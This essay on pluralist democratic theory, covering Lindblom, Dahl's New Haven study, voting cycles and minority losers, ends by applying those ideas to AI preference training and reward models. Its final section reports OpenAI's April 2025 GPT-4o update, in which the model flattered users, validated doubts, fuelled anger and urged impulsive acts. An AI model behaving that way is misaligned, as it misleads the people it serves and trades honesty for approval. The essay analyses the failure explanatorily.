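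Suppose a state legislature is considering a tax on factories to pay for clinics. Each shoe company calculates that, with the tax, its next factory would earn more across the border. The companies don't have to write to the governor, because she can make the same calculation and knows that voters will blame her if the jobs go elsewhere. Teachers can also withhold their work, but they have to persuade one another to join a strike. A company gains by building across the border whether or not others do, so it doesn't face Olson's obstacle to collective action.

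Lindblom's argument is awkward for majoritarians because they rely on voters' power to remove a government that makes them worse off, and in the example this power is what gives the companies their influence over the governor. A majoritarian could answer that the governor is doing what the majority wants, since most people want jobs more than clinics. But the companies set the terms of that choice. Voters could have both if the companies were willing to build in the state with or without the tax.

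Lindblom also thought that business normally keeps certain "grand issues" off the political agenda, including private enterprise itself, the independence of corporations, and the distribution of income and wealth. He concluded that the large private corporation "fits oddly into democratic theory and vision".

Business can still lose if Lindblom is right, but it should do better the more easily companies can take their investment elsewhere. In 1970, for example, Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust fumes by about 90 percent, over the industry's objections. The carmakers had to sell in the United States wherever they built their factories, so they had less leverage over Congress than the shoe companies have over the governor. Lindblom's argument explains influence over taxes and wages much better than influence over abortion or school prayer, which have little effect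 on where companies build factories.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) tested for bias of this kind by comparing 1,779 proposed changes in American federal policy with the preferences of average citizens, richer citizens and organised groups. They concluded that richer citizens and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none. This finding favours a biased pluralism over an open one. Other researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on roughly nine proposals in ten, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often, about 53 percent of the time.

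### Did the theory excuse apathy?

Some critics thought that pluralists treated the public's silence as a good thing. Walker (1966), in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, accused Dahl, Schumpeter, Truman and about ten others of turning democracy from a radical idea into a conservative one. Older theorists, he argued, had valued democracy chiefly because taking part in public affairs develops a person's knowledge and sense of responsibility, and they had described an ideal for people to work towards. In his view, when researchers found that few citizens came near this ideal, Dahl and the others lowered it. They made stability and efficiency the main goals, and several treated widespread apathy as helpful because disputes that involve few people seldom turn violent.

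Walker cited as evidence Lester Milbrath's argument that people should keep urging citizens to be active, even though nobody expected or wanted great masses of them to respond. Milbrath thought this kept leaders aware that anyone had the right to take part. Walker called this a "noble lie" and warned that political scientists who accepted such views could become "sophisticated apologists for the existing political order".

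In *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"*, a reply in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, Dahl (1966) objected that Walker had invented a school of thought by putting very different writers on one list. If believing that leaders have great influence was enough to belong, then Lincoln, Lenin and Walker himself belonged too. Dahl also criticized Walker's references. To show that several theorists thought democracy depended on apathy, Walker had cited a whole chapter of a book on voting, but its writers said in that chapter that some people should be highly interested in politics.

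Dahl's main defence was that he and most of the others had been describing how democracies work. Explaining why many people take no part in politics does not mean approving of it. He called participation rates in the United States and other large polyarchies "deplorably low" and said he wanted much more activity, especially among those who took part least. He pointed to the eight conditions in the *Preface* as a demanding standard for judging governments, and guessed that the United States would rank "well down the list" of democracies if someone measured them by it.

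Dahl could also cite *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* as evidence that he was not content with apathy among the poor. In that 1953 book, he and Lindblom wrote that citizens needn't all be active on every issue, but should have roughly equal opportunities to act, in a realistic and not just a legal sense. They named income, wealth and education among the causes of unequal opportunity.

Dahl responded less well to Walker's other complaint, that pluralists had overlooked social movements. He said that well-defined movements were rare in the United States, and that the long-lived ones turned into parties and pressure groups, which political scientists did study. He added that it was too early to know whether political scientists would pay much attention to the civil rights movement, though Congress had already passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

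Walker had also speculated that low turnout might go with high rates of crime or suicide, since apathy could be a sign of hidden distress. At Dahl's request, Edward Tufte compared the states and found that those with higher turnout tended to have slightly higher suicide rates (the correlations were 0.24 for presidential elections and 0.34 for midterms). Mississippi had the lowest turnout and the second-lowest suicide rate. This counts against the guess about suicide, though comparisons between states are weak evidence about individuals, and Dahl didn't test the guess about crime.

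Krouse took Dahl's defence seriously but still sided with the critics. He allowed that a few lapses into approving language in the last chapter of the *Preface* wouldn't turn a description into a recommendation. He objected instead to the choices that the book leaves open. A reader might expect to choose among dictatorship, polyarchy as it exists, and a fuller democracy. But Dahl wrote that, on the evidence of the time, poorer Americans were less active and more inclined to authoritarian views. If greater activity brought such people into politics, he argued, agreement on the rules would weaken, and polyarchy would probably decline after a while. A reader who accepts this is left with dictatorship and existing polyarchy, and will naturally prefer polyarchy.

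Krouse found a further reason in Dahl's view of human nature. In *Who Governs?*, Dahl wrote that the ordinary citizen is not by nature a political animal and turns to politics only when a government threatens his private life. On this view, participation is a burden that people accept to get the policies they want, so they can be expected to stop once the government responds to them tolerably well. Dahl left out the benefit that Walker cared about most, the effect of political activity on those who take part.

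Dahl's reply successfully defends his own values. He had written in favour of more equal participation before Walker accused him of not wanting it, and Walker had exaggerated what some of the others believed. The reply defends the *Preface* less well. Dahl compared polyarchy mainly with dictatorship there and warned that more participation might be dangerous, which comes close to recommending polyarchy even if he stated only facts.

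But Dahl was right to give the warning if it was true, so much depends on the evidence. He had reason to worry, because turnout rose quickly in Germany in the last years before Hitler took power, and American surveys showed that many people had little commitment to free speech. Walker noted, however, that pluralists who relied on political leaders to protect democracy had little evidence that leaders would do so. They drew mostly on a survey about McCarthyism and a study of attitudes in two small cities, and the survey hadn't examined how people with a given opinion behaved under pressure.

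Dahl's warning assumed that people new to politics would keep their existing attitudes. Pateman argued that people learn to participate by participating, and that those who have some control over decisions at work come to believe they can affect politics too. She also cited evidence that this experience might weaken undemocratic attitudes. If so, newcomers who had learned to participate at work would not threaten a democracy's stability. Pateman admitted that researchers knew too little about workplaces where employees shared in both everyday and high-level decisions to test her theory properly. Neither she nor Dahl could show in 1970 what would happen if many more people took part, and this uncertainty was a poor reason to rule out fuller democracy.

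### Dahl's move towards his critics

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl again argued for fuller democracy. He wrote that large corporations exercise power over people much as governments do, so their employees should help govern them. He considered giving various interest groups seats on company boards, which would have made each company a small polyarchy. He preferred to let employees govern the company themselves, even if productivity fell modestly. But he didn't think democracy at work could replace democracy in the state. Three years earlier he had written that people would never satisfy their wish to control their surroundings by "democratizing the production of aspirin, cars, and television sets". He also suggested choosing some citizens by lot to take part in government, and giving more power to neighbourhoods and medium-sized cities.

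Krouse thought this was a sharper break than Dahl admitted. Dahl still said that a good way of making decisions should satisfy people's choices, use the competence of experts and save time. Those standards favour letting representatives run a company, since meetings take up everyone's time. Dahl's preference for self-government makes sense only if taking part is good for people in itself, as Walker and Pateman had said, and he acknowledged this only occasionally.

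His view of economic inequality changed in a similar way. In 1953, he and Lindblom had expected the United States to make steady progress against it. In a new introduction to the book in 1976, they said that the distribution of income and wealth had hardly changed and that making the country more democratic would require redistributing both. They also rejected the usual picture of American politics as a competition among interest groups, because it ignored the "distinctive privileged position of businessmen". This was a large concession, since the two men had done as much as anyone to establish the theory. In *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982), Dahl added that independent organisations, which he still considered essential to democracy, can help to make injustices permanent and distort the public agenda. Bachrach and Baratz had made a similar point about the agenda twenty years before.

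Manley thought these concessions had left pluralism incoherent. He distinguished "pluralism I", in which no single resource such as money gives a group excessive power, from "pluralism II", in which business plainly has too much. A pluralist doesn't have to believe that all groups are equal, and Dahl called that reading absurd. But Manley argued that pluralism does require some rough balance among groups, and that nobody had said how unequal they could be before the theory was false.

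Manley also objected that Dahl and Lindblom wanted major structural reforms but expected to get them through many small changes, a method they compared to smuggling. They blamed the survival of corporate power partly on the public's "irrational commitment" to private ownership. Manley replied that "where there are addicts, there are pushers," pointing out that both major parties supported capitalism and voters had never had a serious alternative.

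Manley's complaint about balance is a good one, but it also applies to his own theory. He held that owners dominate a capitalist society but conceded that they are "by no means omnipotent", and he didn't say how often they would have to lose before the theory was false. Laws that owners wanted can count as proof of their power, and even laws they opposed can count as concessions to keep the public quiet.

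Dahl made a similar objection in a chapter of *Democracy and its critics* (1989) on whether minority domination is inevitable. He criticized Marxists and three European theorists, Gaetano Mosca, Vilfredo Pareto and Robert Michels, who had claimed that a small minority rules in every society. Dahl accepted that citizens of democratic countries have very unequal influence, which he thought a serious failing, but he found the theories of domination too vague to test. He argued that anyone who claims a minority rules should be able to identify its members, say which decisions they control, and trace how their wishes become policy, and that anyone who claims the rulers control what everyone else believes has to show how they do it.

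Dahl also thought that these theorists had underestimated competition. Michels had studied the German Social Democrats before the First World War and concluded that a few leaders will come to control any large organisation. Dahl answered that a country whose parties are all oligarchies needn't be an oligarchy itself. Most companies are run from the top, but a shoe company that ignores its customers will lose them to a competitor, and a party that ignores voters faces the same danger. This is a sound reply to Michels but a weaker one to Lindblom, who described a pressure that falls on every party alike. Voters who turn out one governor for losing factories will elect another who has the same reason to keep companies happy.

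Dahl did not treat party competition as sufficient. Near the end of the book, he proposed that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens spend a year studying a single issue and then announce their conclusions. Shoe buyers would be included in proportion to their numbers, without having to organise.

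## Whether winning coalitions change

A fair chance of winning on other issues gives a defeated group a reason to accept the result and stay in politics. Shoemakers who lose on the tariff may still get the road or the pension they wanted. If the same coalition won every dispute, the losers would not have this reason, so the moral defence of government by minorities depends heavily on whether the winning coalitions change.

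Winning coalitions can change from issue to issue or over time. A group that loses on tariffs can win on roads in the same year, or win on tariffs after the next election.

### Divisions that cross

Suppose a country settles ten issues by separate votes, and each vote goes 51 percent to 49. If every issue divides people along the same line, the same 49 percent lose all ten votes. If people's views on the ten issues are unrelated, fewer than one person in a thousand loses every time. The margins are the same in both cases, so they don't show how widely the losses are spread.

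Sociologists call the first pattern reinforcing and the second crosscutting, and *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller 2015) applies these terms to majorities. Bentley had described crosscutting when he pictured the country as a sphere cut by hundreds of planes. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (Mackie 2009), a critical survey, explains why pluralists thought crosscutting made democracies stable. They thought it spread the losses and gave people ties to many groups, which made extreme loyalty to any one less likely. It also gave people a reason to treat opponents decently, since an enemy on one issue might be a friend on the next.

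### Miller's defence of unstable majorities

Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, also argued that majorities that contradict one another can help a democracy last. The argument relies on voting cycles, which can occur with only three voters. In the following example, three voters are deciding how to use a budget surplus.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
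| Ada | Schools | Roads | Tax cut |
| Ben | Roads | Tax cut | Schools |
| Cleo | Tax cut | Schools | Roads |

Ada and Cleo prefer schools to roads. Ada and Ben prefer roads to a tax cut. Ben and Cleo prefer a tax cut to schools, so every option loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

If the three choose schools, Ben gets his last choice. But he can propose a tax cut, which Cleo will support, and later propose roads, which Ada will support. He ends up with his first choice although nobody has changed their mind.

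William Riker and other voting theorists regarded cycles as a serious defect, because the result depends on when the voting stops. Miller noticed that the varied, crosscutting preferences pluralists admired were essentially the ones these theorists expected to produce cycles. He suggested that unstable individual decisions might help keep the whole system stable, since a loser could hope to win later on the same issue.

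In his 1992 paper, Miller proved that when majority preferences contain a cycle, there are no permanent losers, meaning people on the losing side of every possible comparison. If someone did lose every comparison, the majority's ranking would be the reverse of theirs, and it couldn't contain a cycle because one person's ranking doesn't. By contrast, a population divided into two blocs with exactly opposite preferences has no cycles, and everyone in the smaller bloc is a permanent loser.

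Mackie objects that if cycles can move policy anywhere, any minority can win, but only because the outcome is arbitrary, which would anger more people than it would console. Miller had answered this worry by arguing that voters who think ahead will keep outcomes near the centre of opinion. Mackie replies that, in that case, a minority with extreme views almost never gets what it wants and can at most join a majority that adopts a centrist policy.

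Cycles may also be too rare to console many losers. Miller assumed that all possible rankings are about equally popular, and Mackie points out that this assumption makes cycles as likely as they can be. If some rankings are even slightly more popular than others, cycles become rarer as the number of voters grows. Feld and Grofman say in *Partial single peakedness* that observers of actual collective decisions have found very few cycles, though some may go undetected.

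The pluralist claim does not depend on cycles. In the country with ten unrelated issues, almost everyone wins sometimes, even if each majority is consistent. Majorities can also change because of a recession, a war or a failed policy. Miller's argument adds a reason why a loser might win without any such change, but the ordinary pluralist case depends much more on whether divisions cut across one another.

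### Who led in New Haven

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl looked for evidence of changing winners in New Haven, Connecticut. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had concluded in 1953 that a small group of business leaders dominated Atlanta, but he relied heavily on what informed people said about who was powerful. Dahl thought researchers should trace actual decisions instead.

Dahl chose three areas: party nominations for public office, urban redevelopment and the public schools. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, the research centered on trying to identify, from interviews and public records, everyone involved in these decisions between 1955 and 1959. For each decision, Dahl noted who had proposed the alternative that prevailed, who had blocked someone else's proposal and whose proposals had failed. He counted these as successes and defeats, and treated the people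 with the largest share of an area's successes as its most influential.

Dahl found that leaders in one area were seldom leaders in another. The main exception was the mayor, Richard Lee, who took office in 1954 and had influence in all three areas. Dahl still thought Lee had to bargain for support, and described him as the leader of an "executive-centered" coalition.

Dahl also tested whether a social or economic elite was behind these leaders. He listed 231 families who had attended the city's debutante ball and 238 "economic notables", mainly company heads, large property owners and bank directors. Only 24 people were on both lists. The economic notables took part in redevelopment 27 times as often as chance would predict, but they were only a tenth of the participants, and many sat on a committee that did little except approve the mayor's plans. He concluded that they were "simply one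 of the many groups" from which influential people sometimes came. He saw resources as unequal but dispersed, so a banker might have money and credit while a party leader had votes.

The sociologist G. William Domhoff disputes nearly all of this in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, an online account of the re-examination he published as a book in 1978. He read the transcripts of Dahl's interviews, with Dahl's permission, and archives that Dahl had not used or had not been able to see. He also compared the membership lists of three social clubs with the boards of the city's largest companies.

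Club membership gave a very different picture of the elite from the debutante ball, where nearly a third of the guests in 1958 and 1959 were Yale professors or administrators. At the city's largest bank, 24 of the 25 directors belonged to at least one of the clubs, as did 43 percent of Dahl's economic notables. This is good evidence that rich businessmen knew one another socially, but not that they got their way.

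Domhoff's complaint about the three areas is more damaging. Both parties required their leaders to live in the city, and most notables lived in the suburbs. The suburbs had their own schools, and many notables in the city used private ones, so they had little reason to care about the eight school decisions that Dahl studied, which included an eye-testing programme and money for school libraries. They cared about what schools cost. A Board of Finance, whose members came overwhelmingly from business, recommended the tax rate and set limits on the budget. If Domhoff is right, the notables stayed out of most school decisions because they already had a say over the one that mattered to them. (The mayor appointed the board, however, so its members depended on him for their seats.)

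The two men's biggest disagreement about the facts was over redevelopment. Dahl wrote that Lee had to "wheedle, cajole, recruit" and threaten to get the notables' support. Domhoff found that the downtown businesses and Yale had backed redevelopment earlier and more strongly than anyone else, and that it had stalled because it needed changes in federal law, a favourable state court ruling and state money for a highway. By 1972, New Haven had received $1,018 per resident in federal grants, more than twice the $453 received by Newark, which ranked second. Dahl credited Lee's team with the city's success in getting money, while Domhoff credits Yale, one of whose trustees, Prescott Bush, sat on the Senate's urban renewal committee.

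Domhoff concedes that Lee and his aides were very important in carrying out the programme, and that most business leaders ended up watching rather than taking part. New Haven did much better than Newark under the same new federal law, so the law can't explain the difference. Yale's connections or a skilful mayor might explain it, but one city's history isn't enough to separate their effects.

Whether winners change depends more on who gained than on who led. Dahl counted the leaders in each area, so he would have counted two different people if a bank sent one lawyer to the redevelopment agency and another to the Board of Finance. Redevelopment gave land to Yale and to downtown businesses, and it forced poor residents out of their neighbourhoods. To show that New Haven's winners rotated, Dahl would have had to find something of comparable value that these residents won on another issue.

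### Which voters keep losing

Elections make it easier to track groups of ordinary people. Hajnal (2009), in *Who Loses in American Democracy?*, used exit polls and a sample of mayoral elections to count how many voters from each demographic group had supported losing candidates. Black voters were consistently more likely than any other group to have backed a loser.

He also counted people who had voted for the loser in the presidential, congressional and gubernatorial contests of a single year. Good Authority's *African American Voters as Superlosers* (2009), a blog post about the article, reports that 41 percent of Black voters did so, compared with 14 percent of Asian Americans, 9 percent of white voters and 4 percent of Latinos. The figure was 24 percent for Democrats and 21 percent for liberals. Many Black voters lost because they were Democrats, but a wide gap remained after Hajnal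 accounted for party and ideology.

If 45 percent of voters back the loser in each of three independent races, about 9 percent will lose all three, which is about the rate for white voters. Real voters often choose the same party in every race, which raises the figure somewhat, but only a very strong pattern would raise it to 41 percent.

Hajnal's data came from before the 2008 presidential election, when about 95 percent of Black voters supported Barack Obama. Most Black voters also supported the winner in 2012 and 2020, so the 41 percent figure isn't permanent. *Who Wins Office?* (Hajnal 2020) nevertheless argues that the odds are against racial minorities, because white Americans make up over 70 percent of active voters and most of them oppose the candidates most minority voters favour.

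Minority voters in the United States lose reliably only where white voters are much more united than they are nationally. If white voters are 70 percent of the electorate and 70 percent of everyone else votes Democratic, Republicans need about 59 percent of the white vote to win. Exit polls put their share at 57 or 58 percent in each of the last three presidential elections, which is why those elections were close. By contrast, in Mississippi, where more than a third of the population is Black and white voters overwhelmingly choose Republicans, no Democrat has won an election for governor since 1999.

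Hajnal found one exception, elections to the House of Representatives. A district can have a Black majority even if its state doesn't, as in the Mississippi Delta, which elected Mike Espy to the House in 1986. But a House member has one vote in 435, and so can win every election and still lose most votes on policy.

Losing elections would matter less if the winners served everyone equally. Clark, writing for the University of California, describes later work in which Hajnal compared people's preferences on federal spending with what the government did over four decades. Black voters were 5 percent more likely than white voters to have the government ignore their preferences. Hajnal found no gap as large between men and women, rich and poor, or liberals and conservatives. The gap is far from total exclusion, but pluralists would expect a group's losses on some issues to be offset by wins on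 others, and Black voters' losses were not offset over those four decades.

### Lobbying contests in which nothing changes

Organised groups are closer than voters to what Dahl had in mind. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues on which groups had lobbied the federal government. They chose the issues by asking each lobbyist they selected which one he or she had most recently taken to Congress, rather than by picking famous disputes (review in the APSA LSS Newsletter, 2010).

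In a presentation to students, Baumgartner (2008) said his team identified 214 sides, slightly more than two per issue, and 2,221 important advocates. Two fifths of the advocates were government officials and the rest were outside lobbyists. The researchers interviewed over 300 people and followed each issue for four years. About 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy.

Baumgartner told the university magazine UNC Endeavors that his team was "all shocked" to find no correlation between the money spent and which side won. One reason may be that rich groups often oppose each other, as shoe importers and manufacturers do.

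This should reassure pluralists who fear that the richest group always gets its way, but it gives less support to the claim that winners change. If most attempts to change policy fail, shoemakers who once won a tariff can keep it for decades while importers, retailers and consumers each try and fail to overturn it. An observer who recorded only the latest contest would see a modest defensive win and miss the earlier contest that gave the shoemakers their advantage, in which money may have mattered a great deal.

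The study included only issues that lobbyists had taken to Congress, so its 98 issues can't show whether people without lobbyists ever win, or whether anyone keeps their grievances from coming up.

### Parties as lasting alliances

Dahl's groups can bargain with different partners on each issue, but Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2012), in *A Theory of Political Parties*, describe groups that commit to particular partners for years. They argue that American parties are best understood as coalitions of interest groups and activists who want particular policies. The groups agree on a programme that each can accept, then work to nominate candidates who will carry it out. Voters pay little attention to most policy, so a party can give its groups much of what they want without losing the election.

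In a party of this kind, the shoemakers, a church and a builders' association might agree to support one another's demands. The shoemakers then oppose the teachers' union in the other party even on school budgets, an issue the shoemakers hardly care about. Cross-cutting divisions start to reinforce one another, and groups trade votes within their own alliance instead of between alliances. Each group tends to win or lose on everything at once, depending on whether its party governs.

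Such a group can still take turns winning, but its turns come when the government changes. The American presidency has changed party five times since 2000, so a group that loses with its party in one election has a fair chance of being in government within eight years. In the meantime, it may suffer losses that are hard to reverse.

Some groups may do badly whichever party wins, even when they belong to the winning coalition. In *Uneasy Alliances* (1999), Paul Frymer argued that Black voters were often captured in this way. Republicans saw little hope of winning them over, and Democrats, knowing they had no other party to turn to, gave more attention to white voters who might switch.

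Polarisation makes capture more likely, but groups of voters still shift between the parties. The Ash Center's *2024 Exit Poll Data Webinar Slides* (2024) show that Democrats' share of non-white voters without a college degree fell from 76 percent in 2016 to 65 percent in 2024, while white graduates went from narrowly Republican to 54 percent Democratic. *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory* (Pew Research Center, 2025), which checked survey respondents against voting records, found that Hispanic voters favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 61 percent to 36 in 2020, but Kamala Harris over Trump by only 51 to 48 in 2024. Trump's share of Black voters rose from 8 percent to 15. Both parties now have an obvious reason to compete for Hispanic voters, but less reason to compete for Black voters, more than four fifths of whom still chose Harris.

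These changes concern voters, whereas Bawn and colleagues' theory is about organised groups. An alliance of groups can stay almost the same even as its electoral support changes. Gun-rights groups and labour unions, for example, have each kept the same main allies for decades despite these changes among voters.

Polarised parties also enact less of their agenda than their control of government suggests. James Curry and Frances Lee found in *The Limits of Party* (2020) that congressional majorities failed on about half their priorities, and that when they succeeded they usually had votes from the other party. Groups that lose an election can therefore still block a bill or bargain over it, which is closer to Dahl's picture than to the one in the parties' campaigns.

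### Telling rotation from exclusion

Suppose five groups face twenty disputes, and three groups win each one. The table shows three possible records, each with sixty wins in total.

| Pattern | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Group E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partners change with each issue | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One fixed coalition | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Two alliances take turns, with A joining both | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

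In all three cases, a majority of the groups wins every dispute, so the cases can be distinguished only by each group's record over many disputes. If group D has a 60 percent chance of winning each dispute, it will lose three in a row about 6 percent of the time, which is ordinary bad luck, and ten in a row about one time in ten thousand. This assumes the disputes are independent, so ten losses to one government should count for less than ten losses spread over several.

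Losing more often than winning doesn't show that a voter is excluded. Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* includes an example with five voters and three issues, in which two voters win every time and the other three, a majority, win only once each. But each of the three wins on a different issue, and if it is the issue they care about most, they don't have much to complain about.

To show that winners rotate, researchers would therefore need evidence that each sizeable group wins a fair share of the disputes it considers most important, against real opposition, and that other groups seek its support. If a group keeps losing those disputes even after governments change, no matter which allies it tries, that would be evidence of permanent exclusion. Researchers should choose the disputes before they look at the results, include demands that never reached a vote, and check that the group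 didn't win only because it agreed with the powerful.

By this standard, Black Southerners before the Voting Rights Act were permanently excluded from most state politics. Black voters today are in an intermediate position nationally. They have helped to elect presidents, but they repeatedly face the same disadvantage across many offices and policies, and in states like Mississippi they are nearly excluded from statewide office.

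Even a fair share of wins may not make up for a particular loss. Shoemakers who lose a tariff and gain a road may reasonably consider themselves compensated, but a New Haven family whose house the city demolished would need a very large win on another issue to do so.

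## How far AI behaviour follows the preferences of the many

An AI model's habits resemble public policy in that one choice affects a great many people. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It needs a default way to respond when a user shares a bad poem, wants a campaign leaflet or asks how to build a bomb. Users don't elect the people who choose these defaults, but their preferences can still influence the model in two ways. In preference training, developers train models on people's ratings of answers. Developers also write behaviour documents, which set out how a model should act, and sometimes ask the public what these should contain.

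### From comparisons to behaviour

Preference training starts with a model that can already write fluently, and it usually has three steps.

1. People see two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they think is better.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the ones people chose tend to score higher.
3. The first model writes a large number of new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

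The reward model stands in for the people in the third step, because nobody could read that many answers.

In the second step, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B has the score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

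Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and the probability rises towards 100 percent as A's lead grows. The reward model looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most likely. If 60 people out of 100 chose A, the best gap is the one for which the formula gives 60 percent:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Suppose A is a blunt verdict on a poem and B is a gentle one. The 60 people who chose A may hardly mind which they get, while the 40 who chose B find A crushing. The gap is 0.41, and it would be the same if the 60 cared passionately and the 40 were nearly indifferent, because each person contributes one choice, as in a referendum.

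This is the strongest case that the preferences of the many govern AI behaviour. An active minority has nothing to bargain over, because the formula involves no legislator to lobby and no second issue on which to trade votes.

The third step can even enlarge the majority's victory. Developers normally limit how far training can pull a model away from the way it wrote before. With the usual form of this limit, training that runs to completion changes the odds of A against B as follows, where β is the strength of the limit:

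new odds = old odds × e^(gap / β)

If β is 1, a model that used to give A and B equally often will now give A 60 percent of the time, matching the share of people who chose A. If β is 0.1, it will give A about 98 percent of the time, and the 40 people who preferred B will almost never see B.

With more than two answers, the reward model can depart from majority rule. Suppose three people out of five rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if all five judge every pair, B wins seven of its ten comparisons and A wins only six, so the reward model gives B the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that preference training implicitly follows this method of counting, known as the Borda count. Choosing B is easy to defend here because it is nobody's last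 choice, even though three of the five people prefer A.

Developers can also deliberately take into account how strongly people prefer one answer to another. For its Llama 2 model in 2023, Meta asked raters how much better the chosen answer was, and it trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two answers' scores when raters said "significantly". Hired raters have less reason to exaggerate than people voting on a tariff would, because they have little at stake in the outcome.

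### Who does the rating

Even a perfect count of choices reflects only the people who made them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the raters for one of OpenAI's early preference-trained models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI chose about forty contractors, using a screening test that partly measured how well their judgements matched the researchers' own, and gave them written instructions on what to prefer. The raters agreed with one another on roughly 73 percent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that such a group clearly couldn't represent everyone the model would affect.

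These contractors rated what the company gave them because it was their job, so they weren't an active minority in Dahl's sense. Whoever hired them and wrote their instructions had far more control over the result than any rater did. The large developers have published little about the raters for their current models, so a description from 2022 is still one of the more informative ones.

The choice of raters matters because people disagree systematically. For the PRISM dataset (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 AI models and rate the answers. The models' rankings depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted.

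A developer can reach many more people by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Each rating covers only one answer, but a reward model can learn from the share of ratings that are positive much as it learns from comparisons. The difficulty is that users choose whether to press a button. The following figures are illustrative.

| Users' view of flattery | Users | Share who leave a rating | Ratings |
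| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mildly dislike it | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Like it | 200 | 10% | 20 |

Of the 28 ratings, 20 (71 percent) favour flattery, which 80 percent of users dislike. If all 1,000 users had compared a flattering answer with a plain one, the plain answer would have led by ln 4, or about 1.39. Trained on only these 28 choices, the reward model puts the flattering answer ahead by ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

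The Bradley–Terry formula can't take account of how strongly users feel, so here strength of feeling affects the result through users' decisions to rate. There are a quarter as many users who like flattery as there are others, so they win if they are more than four times as likely to rate. Hill's candidates faced the same kind of calculation on background checks for gun buyers.

Collecting more ratings in the same way doesn't help. A million users with the same habits would produce 8,000 ratings against flattery and 20,000 for it. The developer would have to survey a random sample of users, including those who never rate responses, or find out what the silent users think and give more weight to the few raters who resemble them.

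### The flattering update of April 2025

Users' ratings played a part in a failure at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

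OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's behaviour document, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

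A developer therefore has to decide how much weight to give users' ratings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users' ratings favour a flattering answer by 0.92 and a second signal favours a plain answer by 0.5. If the developer simply adds the two, the flattering answer wins. If the developer doubles the weight of the second signal, the plain answer wins by 1.0 to 0.92, even though the users' ratings are the same.

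Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good. The company had also given the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more worried about changes in tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests that governed the release measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and released the update.

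The company later said this was "the wrong call". Its staff spent two days watching how people used the update, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as they intended. They changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The participation problem is one possible explanation, since people who enjoy flattery may press the thumbs-up button more often. But most users may have preferred the flattering answers when they read them. Praise is pleasant at the time, and the harm appears later, when the poem goes to a publisher or the impulsive decision turns out badly. The A/B test slightly favours this second explanation. OpenAI gave the update to a group of users and recorded how they used it as well as how they rated it, so the evidence didn't come only from people who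 chose to rate answers. OpenAI published no figures for how many users left ratings or how they differed from the rest, so it is hard to judge between the two explanations.

A representative sample of users would have prevented the failure if a vocal minority had caused it. But if most people enjoy each flattering answer and regret the habit, even a perfect count of their choices would produce the same model.

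To fix the problem, OpenAI gave users' ratings less authority. It promised that problems of behaviour and personality could block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would put more weight on hands-on testing by experts. A few testers can now outweigh the approval of many users. The company defended this by saying that it is responsible for interpreting feedback correctly.

Users could still complain or leave for another chatbot, and OpenAI reversed course within days. But leaving ChatGPT over one behaviour means giving up everything else about it, much as voting out a government over one policy means giving up its other policies. Some users can also become attached to what others dislike, like those who later campaigned to keep GPT‑4o.

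### Who writes the behaviour documents

OpenAI could call the update a failure partly because it had already written down that it didn't want sycophancy. Its behaviour document, the Model Spec, first appeared in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can comment on it or propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Public criticism and feedback forms have also led to changes, but only people who work for OpenAI decide what the final text says.

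The document separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. A user who dislikes flattery, for example, can tell the model to be blunt. This weakens the comparison with a tariff, since a country has to set a single tariff on shoes but each user can choose a different tone. Majorities and minorities are in real conflict mainly over the hard rules and, for people who never change them, the defaults, which OpenAI itself calls "powerful".

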